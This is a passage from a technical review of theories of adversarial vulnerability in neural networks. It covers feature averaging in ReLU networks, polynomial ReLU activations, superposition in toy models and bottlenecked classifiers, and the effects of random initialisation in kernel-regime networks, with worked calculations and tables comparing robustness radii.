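*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes what the hidden units of a two-layer ReLU network learn in a finite number of training steps. Gradient descent trains the hidden weights and biases from very small random values, while the output weights stay fixed. The data form clusters whose centres are exactly perpendicular vectors, and the noise vector added to each centre is about as long as the centre itself.

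After a number of steps of order one over the learning rate, every hidden unit that votes for class $s$ has approximately the same weight vector:

$$w\approx\lambda\sum_{k\,\text{in class}\,s}\frac{\mu_k}{\|\mu_k\|^2}.$$

The factor $\lambda$ is the same for all units and changes with training time. The error in this approximation is small even compared with a single centre's contribution, so each unit gives all the clusters of its class nearly equal weight. However many units the network has, it ends up with just two features. Up to scale, it computes

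$$F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k\,\text{positive}}\mu_k\cdot x\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k\,\text{negative}}\mu_k\cdot x\Big).$$

Clean accuracy approaches 100%, while robust accuracy approaches zero for perturbations of size on the order of $1/\sqrt K$. The whole feature here is an average, whereas a dense mixture adds only a small component to an otherwise clean feature.

The biases help explain the difference. Allen-Zhu and Li set them by a schedule, whereas Li and colleagues train them by gradient descent and prove that they stay negligible. The units therefore have no threshold to make them ignore the other clusters in their class. This supports the suspicion that Allen-Zhu and Li's schedule is partly responsible for separating features.

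The theorem requires the dimension to be at least of order $K^{10}$, which is ten billion for ten clusters if the constant is 1. But the averaging also appears in much smaller dimensions. With ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 training inputs, each unit's weights were about equally aligned with all five centres of its class.

*Neural Collapse Under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min et al., 2025) proves that a related kind of merging occurs on different data, where inputs from the same class are positively correlated and inputs from opposite classes are negatively correlated. Training leads to "neural collapse", in which the network's internal representations of a class become nearly identical. Merging may do little harm on such data, because no class has perpendicular parts to keep separate.

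### What finer labels change

Two-class labels don't identify the clusters within each class. Li and colleagues therefore trained a similar network to predict which of the $K$ clusters an input belongs to, then added up the cluster probabilities in each class to get a two-class prediction. They prove that each hidden unit in this network aligns with a single cluster centre, and that the two-class classifier withstands perturbations of a constant fraction of a centre's length, regardless of the number of clusters.

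A network can fit the finer labels without keeping the features apart. Li and colleagues construct one that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but is fragile, because each of its units adds the sum of its class's centres to its own centre. Gradient descent does not reach this solution, even with nothing added to training to prevent it. With $K$ labels instead of two, the same training method therefore separates features it would otherwise merge.

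They tested this on CIFAR-10 by merging its ten classes into two groups of five. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a two-layer network like the one in the theory, and trained only the new layers. With two labels, each unit's weights were about equally aligned with the average representations of all five classes in its group, whereas with ten labels they aligned mainly with one class. This is good evidence of averaging in the last layers, but it does not show that the earlier layers would average features in the same way, since those layers were already trained.

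Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on odd versus even MNIST digits. On the same two-class task, networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy under PGD than networks trained with two. This result agrees with the theory, but the extra labels might help in other ways, and in this comparison the researchers did not check whether the hidden features had separated. So far, their evidence supports a claim about clustered data and coarse labels, which is narrower than their statement that feature averaging is one of the principal causes of fragility in deep networks.

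### An activation function that separates the clusters

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, had already conjectured that ReLU networks learn class averages. They also proposed to prevent it by changing the activation function instead of the labels. Their polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, replaces a unit's usual output with

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

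With $p=1$ this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, it equals the ordinary ReLU output times $\cos^{p-1}(x,w)$, so a larger $p$ makes a unit respond less to inputs that are only partly aligned with its weight vector.

The power also changes what the unit learns. When the weights are still small, a unit that votes for the positive class turns towards

$$\sum_{k:\,w\cdot\mu_k>0}y_k\cos^{p-1}(\mu_k,w)\,\mu_k,$$

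if the training data consists of the centres themselves. Suppose that a unit starts with cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 to two positive centres. With $p=1$, both centres pull equally hard, so the weaker component catches up and the unit moves towards their average. With $p=3$, the pulls are in the ratio $0.36:0.09$, or four to one, and the stronger component extends its lead. At $p=2$, the pulls are proportional to the existing components, so their ratio stays the same. The switch from merging to separating therefore happens at $p=2$.

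#### What is proved and what was conjectured

Min and Vidal's 2024 robustness theorem concerns two classifiers that they wrote down explicitly. One is the averaged classifier $F$, and the other keeps the clusters separate:

$$F^{(p)}(x)=\sum_{k\,\text{positive}}\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_k\cdot x)^p-\sum_{k\,\text{negative}}\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_k\cdot x)^p.$$

They proved that, when the noise is small enough, $F$ fails under perturbations just larger than $1/\sqrt K$, while $F^{(p)}$ with $p\ge2$ withstands perturbations up to nearly $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$. They only conjectured that trained networks approach these classifiers, and supported this with experiments and a partial analysis of early training. Later work has proved versions of both halves of the conjecture.

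| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| $F$ fails at about $1/\sqrt K$, and $F^{(p)}$ at about 0.71 | proved by Min and Vidal in 2024 |
| Trained ReLU networks approach $F$ | conjectured by Min and Vidal in 2024; proved by Li and colleagues for fixed output weights |
| Trained pReLU networks approach $F^{(p)}$ | conjectured by Min and Vidal in 2024 for $p\ge3$, up to some limit; proved by them in 2025 for $p>2$, with restrictions |
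| No classifier withstands perturbations of 0.71 | proved by Min and Vidal in 2025 |

*Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) studies this kind of clustered data, formally called a Gaussian mixture model (GMM). It shows that at a radius of $\sqrt2/2$, every classifier has a robust error at least as large as the smaller class's share of the clusters. Assigning each input to the nearest centre is robust at radii close to this limit, and so is a pReLU network after ordinary clean training. The proof also gives a finite training time, so it does not depend on the slow final approach to a max-margin solution.

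The proof has significant restrictions. It uses squared loss instead of logistic loss, and it requires each unit to start clearly closer to one centre than to the others, or facing away from all the centres of its class. Random starting weights in high dimensions do not meet this second requirement. In Min and Vidal's experiments, random starts still led to the robust classifier, but the units took longer to align with the centres.

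Other experiments in the same paper show that the robust outcome is easily lost. On 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a four-layer ReLU network and a tanh network were both fragile. A pReLU network also became fragile when its starting weights were large. So did a network that omitted the division by $\|w\|^{p-1}$. That network can represent exactly the same functions, so only the path of training can explain the difference. The result for large starting weights is harder to interpret, because large weights push training towards the lazy regime and also leave more of the random initial function in directions that the data does not cover.

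#### Beyond ideal clusters

Min and Vidal (2024) trained pReLU networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. Robust accuracy rose with $p$, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary ReLU. But the units did not learn the individual digits, although the theory might suggest they would. The hidden representations did vary along more directions, which Min and Vidal think may explain the improvement. A pReLU network was also more robust when it classified the ten digits separately, a task without the assumed subclasses. pReLU may therefore help for reasons other than keeping clusters apart.

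The cluster assumption may fit the internal representations of trained networks better than raw images. Min and Vidal passed a different set of photographs through a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet and found that the resulting representations formed clusters. When they arbitrarily grouped the photographs' 256 classes into ten larger ones, pReLU networks trained on the representations were again more accurate and more robust. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate clusters of this kind to obtain formal robustness guarantees.

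### One hundred clusters, with learned and fixed features

A small example shows how much of this fragility is due to feature learning. The calculation does not appear in any of these papers. Take $K=100$ perpendicular centres of length 1, with 50 in each class, and ignore the noise around them. The attacker starts at a positive centre $\mu_1$ and moves a distance $r$ along

$$\delta=-\frac{r}{\sqrt K}\sum_k y_k\mu_k.$$

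This lowers the input's component along every positive centre by $r/10$ and raises its component along every negative centre by $r/10$.

#### Learned features

In the averaged classifier $F$, the positive unit's output falls from 1 to $1-50\cdot r/10=1-5r$, and the negative unit's output rises from 0 to $5r$. Their difference is $1-10r$, which reaches zero at $r=0.10$.

For the separated classifier with $p=2$, the attacker has to make the negative components, taken together, as long as the positive ones. If it lowers the component along $\mu_1$ by $a$, the negative components need a combined length of $1-a$. The whole perturbation then has length at least

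$$\sqrt{a^2+(1-a)^2},$$

which is smallest at $a=1/2$, where it equals $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$. Spreading the attack over many negative clusters does not help, and for $p>2$ it makes the attack weaker.

Keeping features separate is not enough to make a network robust. With $p=1$, each unit has its own centre, but all 50 negative units respond in proportion to any small push. The best attack lowers the component along $\mu_1$ and raises the components along all 50 negative centres, and it succeeds with a perturbation of size $1/\sqrt{51}\approx0.14$. Vardi and colleagues' network without biases has the same weakness.

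#### Fixed features

Now fit the same centres with a fixed kernel that depends only on the inner product, $\kappa(x\cdot x')$. The kernel matrix has $\kappa(1)$ on the diagonal and $\kappa(0)$ everywhere else. Because the labels add up to zero, the $\kappa(0)$ terms partly cancel, and multiplying the matrix by the label vector $Y$ gives $(\kappa(1)-\kappa(0))\,Y$. The kernel predictor that fits every label is therefore

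$$f(x)=\frac{\sum_k y_k\,\kappa(\mu_k\cdot x)}{\kappa(1)-\kappa(0)}.$$

At $\mu_1$ this equals 1. Under the attack, the inner products with the other 99 centres change from 0 to $\pm r/10$, each in the direction that lowers the output. To first order, and ignoring the change in the single term for $\mu_1$,

$$f(\mu_1+\delta)\approx1-\frac{\kappa'(0)\sqrt K}{\kappa(1)-\kappa(0)}\,r.$$

Setting this to zero gives

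$$r\approx\frac{\kappa(1)-\kappa(0)}{\kappa'(0)\sqrt K}.$$

For an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained, the NTK on inputs of length 1 is, up to a constant factor,

$$\kappa(u)=\frac{2u(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}}{\pi}.$$

This gives $\kappa(1)=2$, $\kappa(0)=1/\pi\approx0.318$ and $\kappa'(0)=1$, so to first order $r\approx1.68/10\approx0.17$. The exact kernel gives 0.16 along the same attack, allowing for the slight change in the input's length. If only the hidden layer is trained, as in Tsilivis and Kempe's kernel, the first-order value is 0.20 and the exact value is 0.19.

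The kernel $\kappa(u)=u^2$ behaves very differently. Its features are the products of pairs of input coordinates, which are fixed before training. Since $\kappa'(0)=0$, the first-order attack has no effect, so the exact formula is needed:

$$f(x)=\sum_k y_k(\mu_k\cdot x)^2.$$

Changing its sign again requires making the negative part of the input as long as the positive part, which takes a perturbation of 0.71.

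| Predictor | Hidden features | Radius at which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Linear kernel, $\kappa(u)=u$ | fixed | 0.10 |
| Averaged ReLU features | learned | 0.10 |
| Separate ReLU features without thresholds | learned | 0.14 |
| Two-layer ReLU NTK, both layers trained | fixed | 0.16 |
| Quadratic kernel, $\kappa(u)=u^2$ | fixed | 0.71 |
| Separate features with $p\ge2$ | learned | 0.71 |

#### Where the weakness comes from

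On this data, fragility depends on how much the predictor relies on the linear function $\sum_k y_k\mu_k\cdot x$, not on whether the features were learned. This function classifies every centre correctly, but a perturbation of 0.10 reverses its output, so it is a useful, non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The averaged network relies on it entirely. The NTK predictor contains it with weight $\kappa'(0)/(\kappa(1)-\kappa(0))\approx0.59$, and separate ReLU units contain it with weight one half, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)=(u+|u|)/2$. The quadratic kernel and the pReLU units with $p\ge2$ do not contain it, because their response to a small signal has zero slope.

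Feature learning can therefore remove this weakness or leave it in place, depending on the activation function and the labels. In this example, a ReLU network that learns averages is somewhat more fragile than its own kernel, but the radius at which each fails shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$. With 10,000 clusters, the radius would be about 0.010 for the network and 0.017 for its kernel, while the quadratic kernel's would still be 0.71.

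The quadratic kernel works this well because it suits the data. It gives $x$ and $-x$ the same output, so it could not classify even clean inputs correctly if two opposite centres had different labels. The NTK figures also leave out the random initial function, which a real lazy network would normally keep.

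## Superposition: vulnerability from packing many features into few dimensions

Feature averaging can happen even in a network with enough hidden units to keep every feature apart. Another theory concerns networks with too few, where a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition, and it makes the features overlap and interfere. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it mainly because it makes networks hard to interpret, but noticed that it could also produce adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that it is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one.

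### One hundred features in twenty hidden units

Gorton and Lewis use a small network from the earlier work. Its input $x$ lists the strengths of 100 features. Each is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into 20 hidden numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

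The network stores feature $i$ along column $w_i$ of $W$ and reads it back along the same direction. Training minimises the squared error between $\hat x$ and $x$.

Twenty dimensions have room for only 20 perpendicular directions. When features are usually present, overlapping directions cause large errors, and the network stores about as many features as it has dimensions. When features are rare, two overlapping ones seldom occur together, and a negative bias $b$ can remove most of the small errors that remain, so the network stores more features. Because a stored feature's direction has a length of about 1, the sum of all squared weights divided by 20 gives the number of features per dimension.

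### How a push on one feature moves another

Take two features whose directions have length 1 and an inner product of 0.3. The hidden layer contains $h=x_1w_1+x_2w_2$, so reading back feature 1 gives

$$w_1\cdot h=x_1+0.3\,x_2.$$

Suppose feature 1 is absent, feature 2 has strength 0.6, and the bias is $-0.2$. The read-out for feature 1 is 0.18, and the bias brings the output down to zero, which is correct. If an attacker raises feature 2 by 0.1, the read-out becomes 0.21, and feature 1 appears in the output although still absent from the input. If the two features' directions were perpendicular, no change to feature 2 could make feature 1 appear.

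An attacker can also push all the overlapping features at once. A perturbation of length $r$ can change the read-out of feature $i$ by up to

$$r\sqrt{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}.$$

Without overlap, this is $r$. With 100 directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions, the sum under the root averages at least $100/20=5$, so a typical read-out can move about $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ times as far. (This estimate is not from the papers, and it ignores the ReLU.) An overlap of about 0.2 between any two features is enough to produce this effect. Ordinary inputs contain few features at a time, so training on them does little to discourage such overlaps.

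Elhage and colleagues describe the resulting weights for one feature as $(1,\epsilon,-\epsilon,\epsilon,\dots)$. These weights closely resemble a hidden unit with a dense mixture, which has one strong feature and a little of all the others. But in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, the features are perpendicular and there are more hidden units than features, so nothing forces the features to overlap. Gradient descent adds the mixture anyway. Finding such weights in a trained network therefore does not show that the network has run out of dimensions.

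### Interventions on the toy model

The toy model has no classes, so vulnerability here means how much a perturbation increases the reconstruction error. Elhage and colleagues allowed perturbations up to 10% of the average input's length and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks, lowering the probability that a feature is present from 1 to 0.1. They attacked each network by adding a little noise to the input and then taking one gradient step, with the same 10% budget. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The correlation between the two was about 0.99 with the attack from the earlier work, which targets one feature at a time.

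To change robustness, Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair they examined most closely, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the non-robust network as in the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had also tried adversarial training, but it removed superposition completely only when the attacks reached 80% of the input's length.

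Gorton and Lewis conclude that, in toy models, superposition controls robustness and robustness controls superposition. However, each intervention also changes other things. Raising the sparsity, for example, changes the test data. Gorton and Lewis reply that this should work against their result, since sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs and so give an attacker less to exploit. The attack budget also shrinks by a factor of about three over the same range, which supports their reply.

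A harder problem is that a network without superposition can keep at most 20 of the 100 features. Networks with more superposition therefore respond to more features and also have more overlap between them. Either difference could make a network easier to attack, and an experiment with a fixed number of hidden units cannot separate their effects.

The adversarial training experiment keeps the data distribution fixed, but it cannot show that less superposition made the networks robust. The new training objective could have separately reduced superposition and increased robustness. The robust networks were also often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so something else must have changed. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements of overlapping features are less vulnerable to attack than others.

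### Which features adversarial training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers an explanation for the second result. Elimadi found that adversarially trained networks dropped more features than cleanly trained ones in the same toy model, at four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90. A feature counts as dropped if its vector in $W$ is shorter than 0.01.

To find out which features these were, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 to make them strong, and the values of 70 by 0.2 to make them weak, like non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, while clean training dropped none at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training abandons non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition.

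The data partly guarantee this result. At a sparsity of 0.8, a typical input has a length of about 13, nearly all of it from the strong features, so the attack budget is about 1.3. A weak feature is never larger than 0.2, so an attacker can easily overwrite it. All the weak features make up only about 0.3% of the squared signal, so dropping them barely increases the network's error. The task also has no labels, so "non-robust" here just means weak, whereas for Ilyas and colleagues a non-robust feature has to help predict the label.

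If Elimadi's explanation is right, the adversarial training experiment is weaker evidence that superposition causes vulnerability. The networks may have become robust because they stopped responding to fragile features, which also reduced superposition. They also still had 30 features in 20 dimensions, so they became more robust without eliminating superposition.

### Attacks that follow the overlaps

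*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) studies classifiers, which brings the theory closer to adversarial examples in the usual sense. In its artificial task, each input coordinate gives evidence for one of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network maps the input through a bottleneck of $m$ dimensions and then computes a score for each class, with no nonlinearity. The researchers can recompute the correct class after an attack, so they count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

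If $E$ is the matrix that maps inputs to the bottleneck and $w_c$ is the direction that gives the score for class $c$, the best $\ell_2$ perturbation for raising class $t$ relative to class $s$ is

$$\delta\propto E^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

In the trained networks, coordinates with evidence for class $c$ enter the bottleneck approximately along $w_c$. The attack therefore changes them in proportion to $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$. If the class directions overlap, the attack also changes coordinates unrelated to either $s$ or $t$.

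PGD attacks matched this formula closely, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula is the gradient of a linear function and PGD follows gradients. In their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also note that the formula alone does not show that superposition is the source of the vulnerability.

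Changing the size of the bottleneck is a better test. When it had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With narrower bottlenecks, accuracy under attack fell as the number of classes per dimension rose:

| Bottleneck dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
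|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, since the two largest totals tend to be closer together. One comparison in the table largely avoids this problem. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. The second network had slightly more classes to tell apart but much more room for them. This is good evidence that crowding can cause vulnerability, at least in a linear network on this task.

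The toy networks also help explain why attacks transfer. Rotating all the directions in the bottleneck together leaves the best attack unchanged, so two networks share attacks if their features have the same overlaps. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data made every network arrange the classes in nearly the same way.

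### Bottlenecks in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then added bottlenecks before the final layer of vision transformers, a common type of image classifier. For each successful attack, they measured how far the perturbation pushed the score of every class other than the original and the target, and compared this with the overlaps between class directions. These are their results on CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 2/255 per pixel value:

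| Bottleneck dimensions | Mean overlap between classes | Correlation of attack with overlaps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations show that overlaps between classes predict which other scores an attack changes. Some correlation is expected because each score is a linear function of the bottleneck's activations, so moving them towards one class direction necessarily raises the scores of classes with similar directions. A similar pattern appeared without an added bottleneck when stronger weight decay made the representations effectively lower-dimensional.

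The last column is a problem for the causal claim. Widening the bottleneck reduced the overlap by a factor of five, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. As a share of clean accuracy, it fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability does not come from a general loss of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose along with clean accuracy. But the figures also suggest that overlap in the final layer is not what limits robustness in these networks. Superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, might still limit it.

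### Estimating superposition from activations

Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary image model, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. More superposition should make the activations harder to rebuild, because there are more features to find and they interfere more with each other.

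They compared ResNet-18 networks trained on clean ImageNet images with others trained against $\ell_2$ attacks of size 1, 3 and 5. Autoencoders that used 8, 16 or 32 dictionary entries at a time had lower reconstruction error on the more robust networks. Adversarial images also activated more dictionary entries than clean ones. In the last stage, the average count rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, although a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

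Because adversarial training is an intervention, the first result is causal evidence that it makes activations easier to reconstruct. The result is weaker evidence that it reduces superposition. Gorton and Lewis write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the reconstruction error, but a network that discards information about its input might also have simpler activations. The rise in active entries could also occur without the attack exploiting interference, because adversarial images produce unusual activations that an autoencoder may need more entries to rebuild.

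Another reason to be careful with autoencoders is that their scores can reflect things other than learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied autoencoders to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, reconstruction quality was similar for trained models and for models with random weights. This does not invalidate a comparison between two trained networks.

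A different measure gave a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, computed an effective number of features from how evenly activation is spread over the dictionary entries:

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is entry $i$'s share of the total activation. Their measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons. In toy models, where they could check the answer, estimates from autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the weights.

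If adversarial training works by reducing superposition, $F$ should fall. On ten-class tasks it fell by up to 60% in some small networks, but on two-class tasks it rose to as much as twice its starting value. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, while networks without it have to drop some. They leave open whether the link between superposition and robustness is causal.

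If $F$ measures superposition properly, these results contradict the claim that robustness always requires less superposition. They do not rule out that interference causes vulnerability, because a network could store more features but arrange them so that their overlaps do less harm. Shi and colleagues reach a similar view of the whole literature. Controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but we don't yet know how common this mechanism is in deep networks or whether it is necessary for vulnerability.

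### Networks that never learn features

Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can explain why essentially all neural networks have adversarial examples. Random and lazy networks are a difficult case for this claim. The lazy networks in the experiments of Wang and colleagues had at least 1,000 hidden units for at most 784 input coordinates, so they were not short of dimensions. If a shortage of dimensions were the cause, widening a random network should also help, but Montanari and Wu's theorem covers networks of unlimited width.

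One reply is that superposition is only one of several causes of vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues claim that it is sufficient but not necessary. They argue that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and that superposition may be that weakness mainly in networks with limited capacity. Gorton and Lewis also allow for other causes. On this view, the fragility of random networks is compatible with superposition causing vulnerability, but it counts against superposition being the primary cause of adversarial examples in general.

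Another option is to widen the definition to cover networks without learned features. Heap and colleagues, who were not writing about adversarial examples, suggest how this might work. If the data already combine many sparse features $z$ into fewer dimensions, as $x=Dz$, then a layer with random weights $W$ outputs $(WD)z$, which has the same form. A random network can therefore pass on superposition from its input. In their small experiments, random networks sometimes seemed to increase it.

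But unlike this kind of superposition, the fragility of random networks doesn't depend on the data. Daniely and Shacham's theorem holds for any fixed input, whether or not it comes from data with sparse features.

For superposition, Shi and colleagues and Stevinson and colleagues both require that a decoder can recover the individual features, at least approximately. This excludes a linear classifier with random weights, which combines all $d$ coordinates into one number, because nobody can recover $d$ arbitrary coordinates from a single number. An even wider definition could include that classifier by counting any output that responds to many input directions at once. Superposition would then be little more than another name for sensitivity to many small changes, which Goodfellow and colleagues had already described for linear models in 2014.

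## Is kernel vulnerability due to fixed features, random initialisation or overfitting?

If superposition does not explain why lazy networks are fragile, their fixed features are an obvious possible cause. But a lazy network also keeps part of its random initial function, and long training makes it fit every label, including wrong ones. Either of these could make a network fragile regardless of its features.

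### What training leaves of the initial function

The closed-form solution for a lazy network trained to the end splits into two parts:

$$f_\infty(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}Y+\Big[f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)\Big].$$

The first part is what the network would have learned if its initial function had been zero. The bracketed term is the initial function minus what the kernel predicts for it from its values at the training points. This term is zero at the training points and does not depend on the labels. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (2019) derives a similar decomposition and estimates how much error the term adds on new inputs.

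A linear model shows why leftover initial weights matter for robustness. Suppose that the inputs have 784 coordinates and length 1, that the training data varies along only 100 directions, and that fitting labels of $\pm1$ requires a weight vector of length 3 within those directions. Gradient descent changes the weights only along those 100 directions, so standard normal starting weights keep their component along the other 684, which has length about $\sqrt{684}\approx26$. The decision boundary is then $1/3\approx0.33$ away from a training point if the weights start at zero, but only about 0.04 away if they start at random values, although both models give the same output on every training point.

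More data reduces the leftover, but this can be very slow. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2024) proves that, for very wide ReLU networks with standard random initialisation, the squared error on new inputs cannot shrink faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$ with $n$ training examples, however smooth the target is and even with the best stopping time. Halving the error then takes four times as much data when $d=3$, but about $10^{79}$ times as much when $d=784$. The rate is this slow because the initial function is too rough for the kernel to learn efficiently. When the initial function is zero, the rate improves as the target becomes smoother. The theorem is about ordinary error, but a rough leftover between the training points can also give an attacker steep gradients to follow.

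### Starting the network at zero

Mirrored initialisation, which pairs two identical copies of a network, removes the initial function without changing the kernel. If the copies are $g^{(1)}$ and $g^{(2)}$, the output is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big[g^{(1)}(x)-g^{(2)}(x)\Big].$$

A mirrored network's output is zero until training moves the weights of its two copies in opposite directions. Each copy contributes half of the original tangent kernel, so the total kernel is unchanged. Any difference in robustness between a mirrored lazy network and a standard one must therefore come from the initial function.

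The lazy-network theorem of Wang and colleagues does not cover mirrored networks. Its proof requires every hidden unit to have independent random weights, which produce the large input gradient. In a mirrored network, each unit is paired with another that has the same weights and the opposite sign, so the input gradient is exactly zero at the start of training.

The proof's bounds on how much lazy training can change the gradient even suggest the opposite conclusion. A mirrored network's gradient starts at zero, so if the network is wide enough, the gradient stays at most of order $C_0$ in any dimension $d$, where $C_0$ is the constant that sets the size of the lazy ball. At an input where the output is 1, the first estimate of the distance to the boundary is then at least of order $1/C_0$, which does not shrink as $d$ grows.

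This rough calculation does not show that mirrored networks are robust. Some datasets may require larger weight movements as the dimension grows, and $C_0$ would then have to grow too. But any resulting fragility would depend on the data and labels, whereas the original theorem holds for any data on the unit sphere.

### Fixed features with unlimited data

To study features without overfitting, one can assume an unlimited supply of training examples. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, do this for inputs $x$ with independent standard normal coordinates and a quadratic target,

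$$f_\star(x)=x^\top Bx-\mathrm{tr}(B),$$

where $B$ is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The number of hidden units $m$ and the dimension $d$ grow in proportion to each other.

They measure sensitivity by the mean squared input gradient,

$$\mathfrak S(f)^2=\mathbb E_x\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2^2.$$

For a small budget $\delta$, an attacker can change the output at $x$ by about $\delta\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|$, so $\delta^2\,\mathfrak S(f)^2$ approximates the mean squared change. The task is regression, so there is no decision boundary or critical radius. Dohmatob and Bietti divide a model's sensitivity by the target's, and its test error by the error of always predicting zero. A perfect model therefore has a normalised error of 0 and a normalised sensitivity of 1.

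They compare three models:

- In the fully trained network, gradient descent adjusts the hidden weights of quadratic units. It finds the best approximation of $B$ that $m$ units can represent, which keeps the $m$ largest eigenvalues.
- The random-feature model freezes random hidden weights and trains only the output weights. When units greatly outnumber inputs, its error tends to $1-\alpha^2$ and its sensitivity to $\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ measures how well the covariance $\Gamma$ of the random weights matches the target:
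$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(B\Gamma)}{\|B\|_F\,\|\Gamma\|_F}.$$
- The neural-tangent model is the linearised network without its initial function. With at least as many units as inputs, it learns the target exactly.

Here $\|B\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $B$. As an example, let half of the eigenvalues of $B$ be 1 and the other half 0, and let the random weights favour no direction. The formulas then give these values:

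| Model | Hidden units | Normalised test error | Normalised sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | $d/4$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fully trained | $d/2$ or more | 0 | 1 |
| Random features | many times $d$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neural tangent, no initial function | $d$ or more | 0 | 1 |

#### Why error and sensitivity sum to one

In every row, the error and the sensitivity add up to 1. Dohmatob and Bietti present this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but it seems to reflect only how much of the target each model learns. With these inputs, a quadratic function $x^\top Ax-\mathrm{tr}(A)$ has variance $2\|A\|_F^2$ and sensitivity $4\|A\|_F^2$, so its sensitivity is always twice its variance. A least-squares fit divides the target's variance into a share that the model reproduces, which equals the normalised sensitivity, and a share that it misses, which is the normalised error. A model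 can therefore be less sensitive than the target only by failing to learn part of it.

The rule holds for any $B$ in the fully trained network. For random features, it holds in the limit of many more units than inputs, because narrower models with other activations also contain parts that are not quadratic. For the neural-tangent model, Dohmatob and Bietti state the rule only when $B$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. For other targets, their formula gives a sum below 1 if there are fewer units than inputs, but this seems to be an error. The solution in their proof halves some components that the best fit would keep in full, and the variance argument implies that the rule holds for the best fit for every $B$.

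None of the three models is more sensitive than the target. In this setting, fixed features can reduce accuracy but do not add fragility. However, the setting is favourable because the inputs vary equally in every direction, so any fragile component in the model adds to its ordinary error, and unlimited data corrects it. Images, by contrast, vary much less in some directions than in others.

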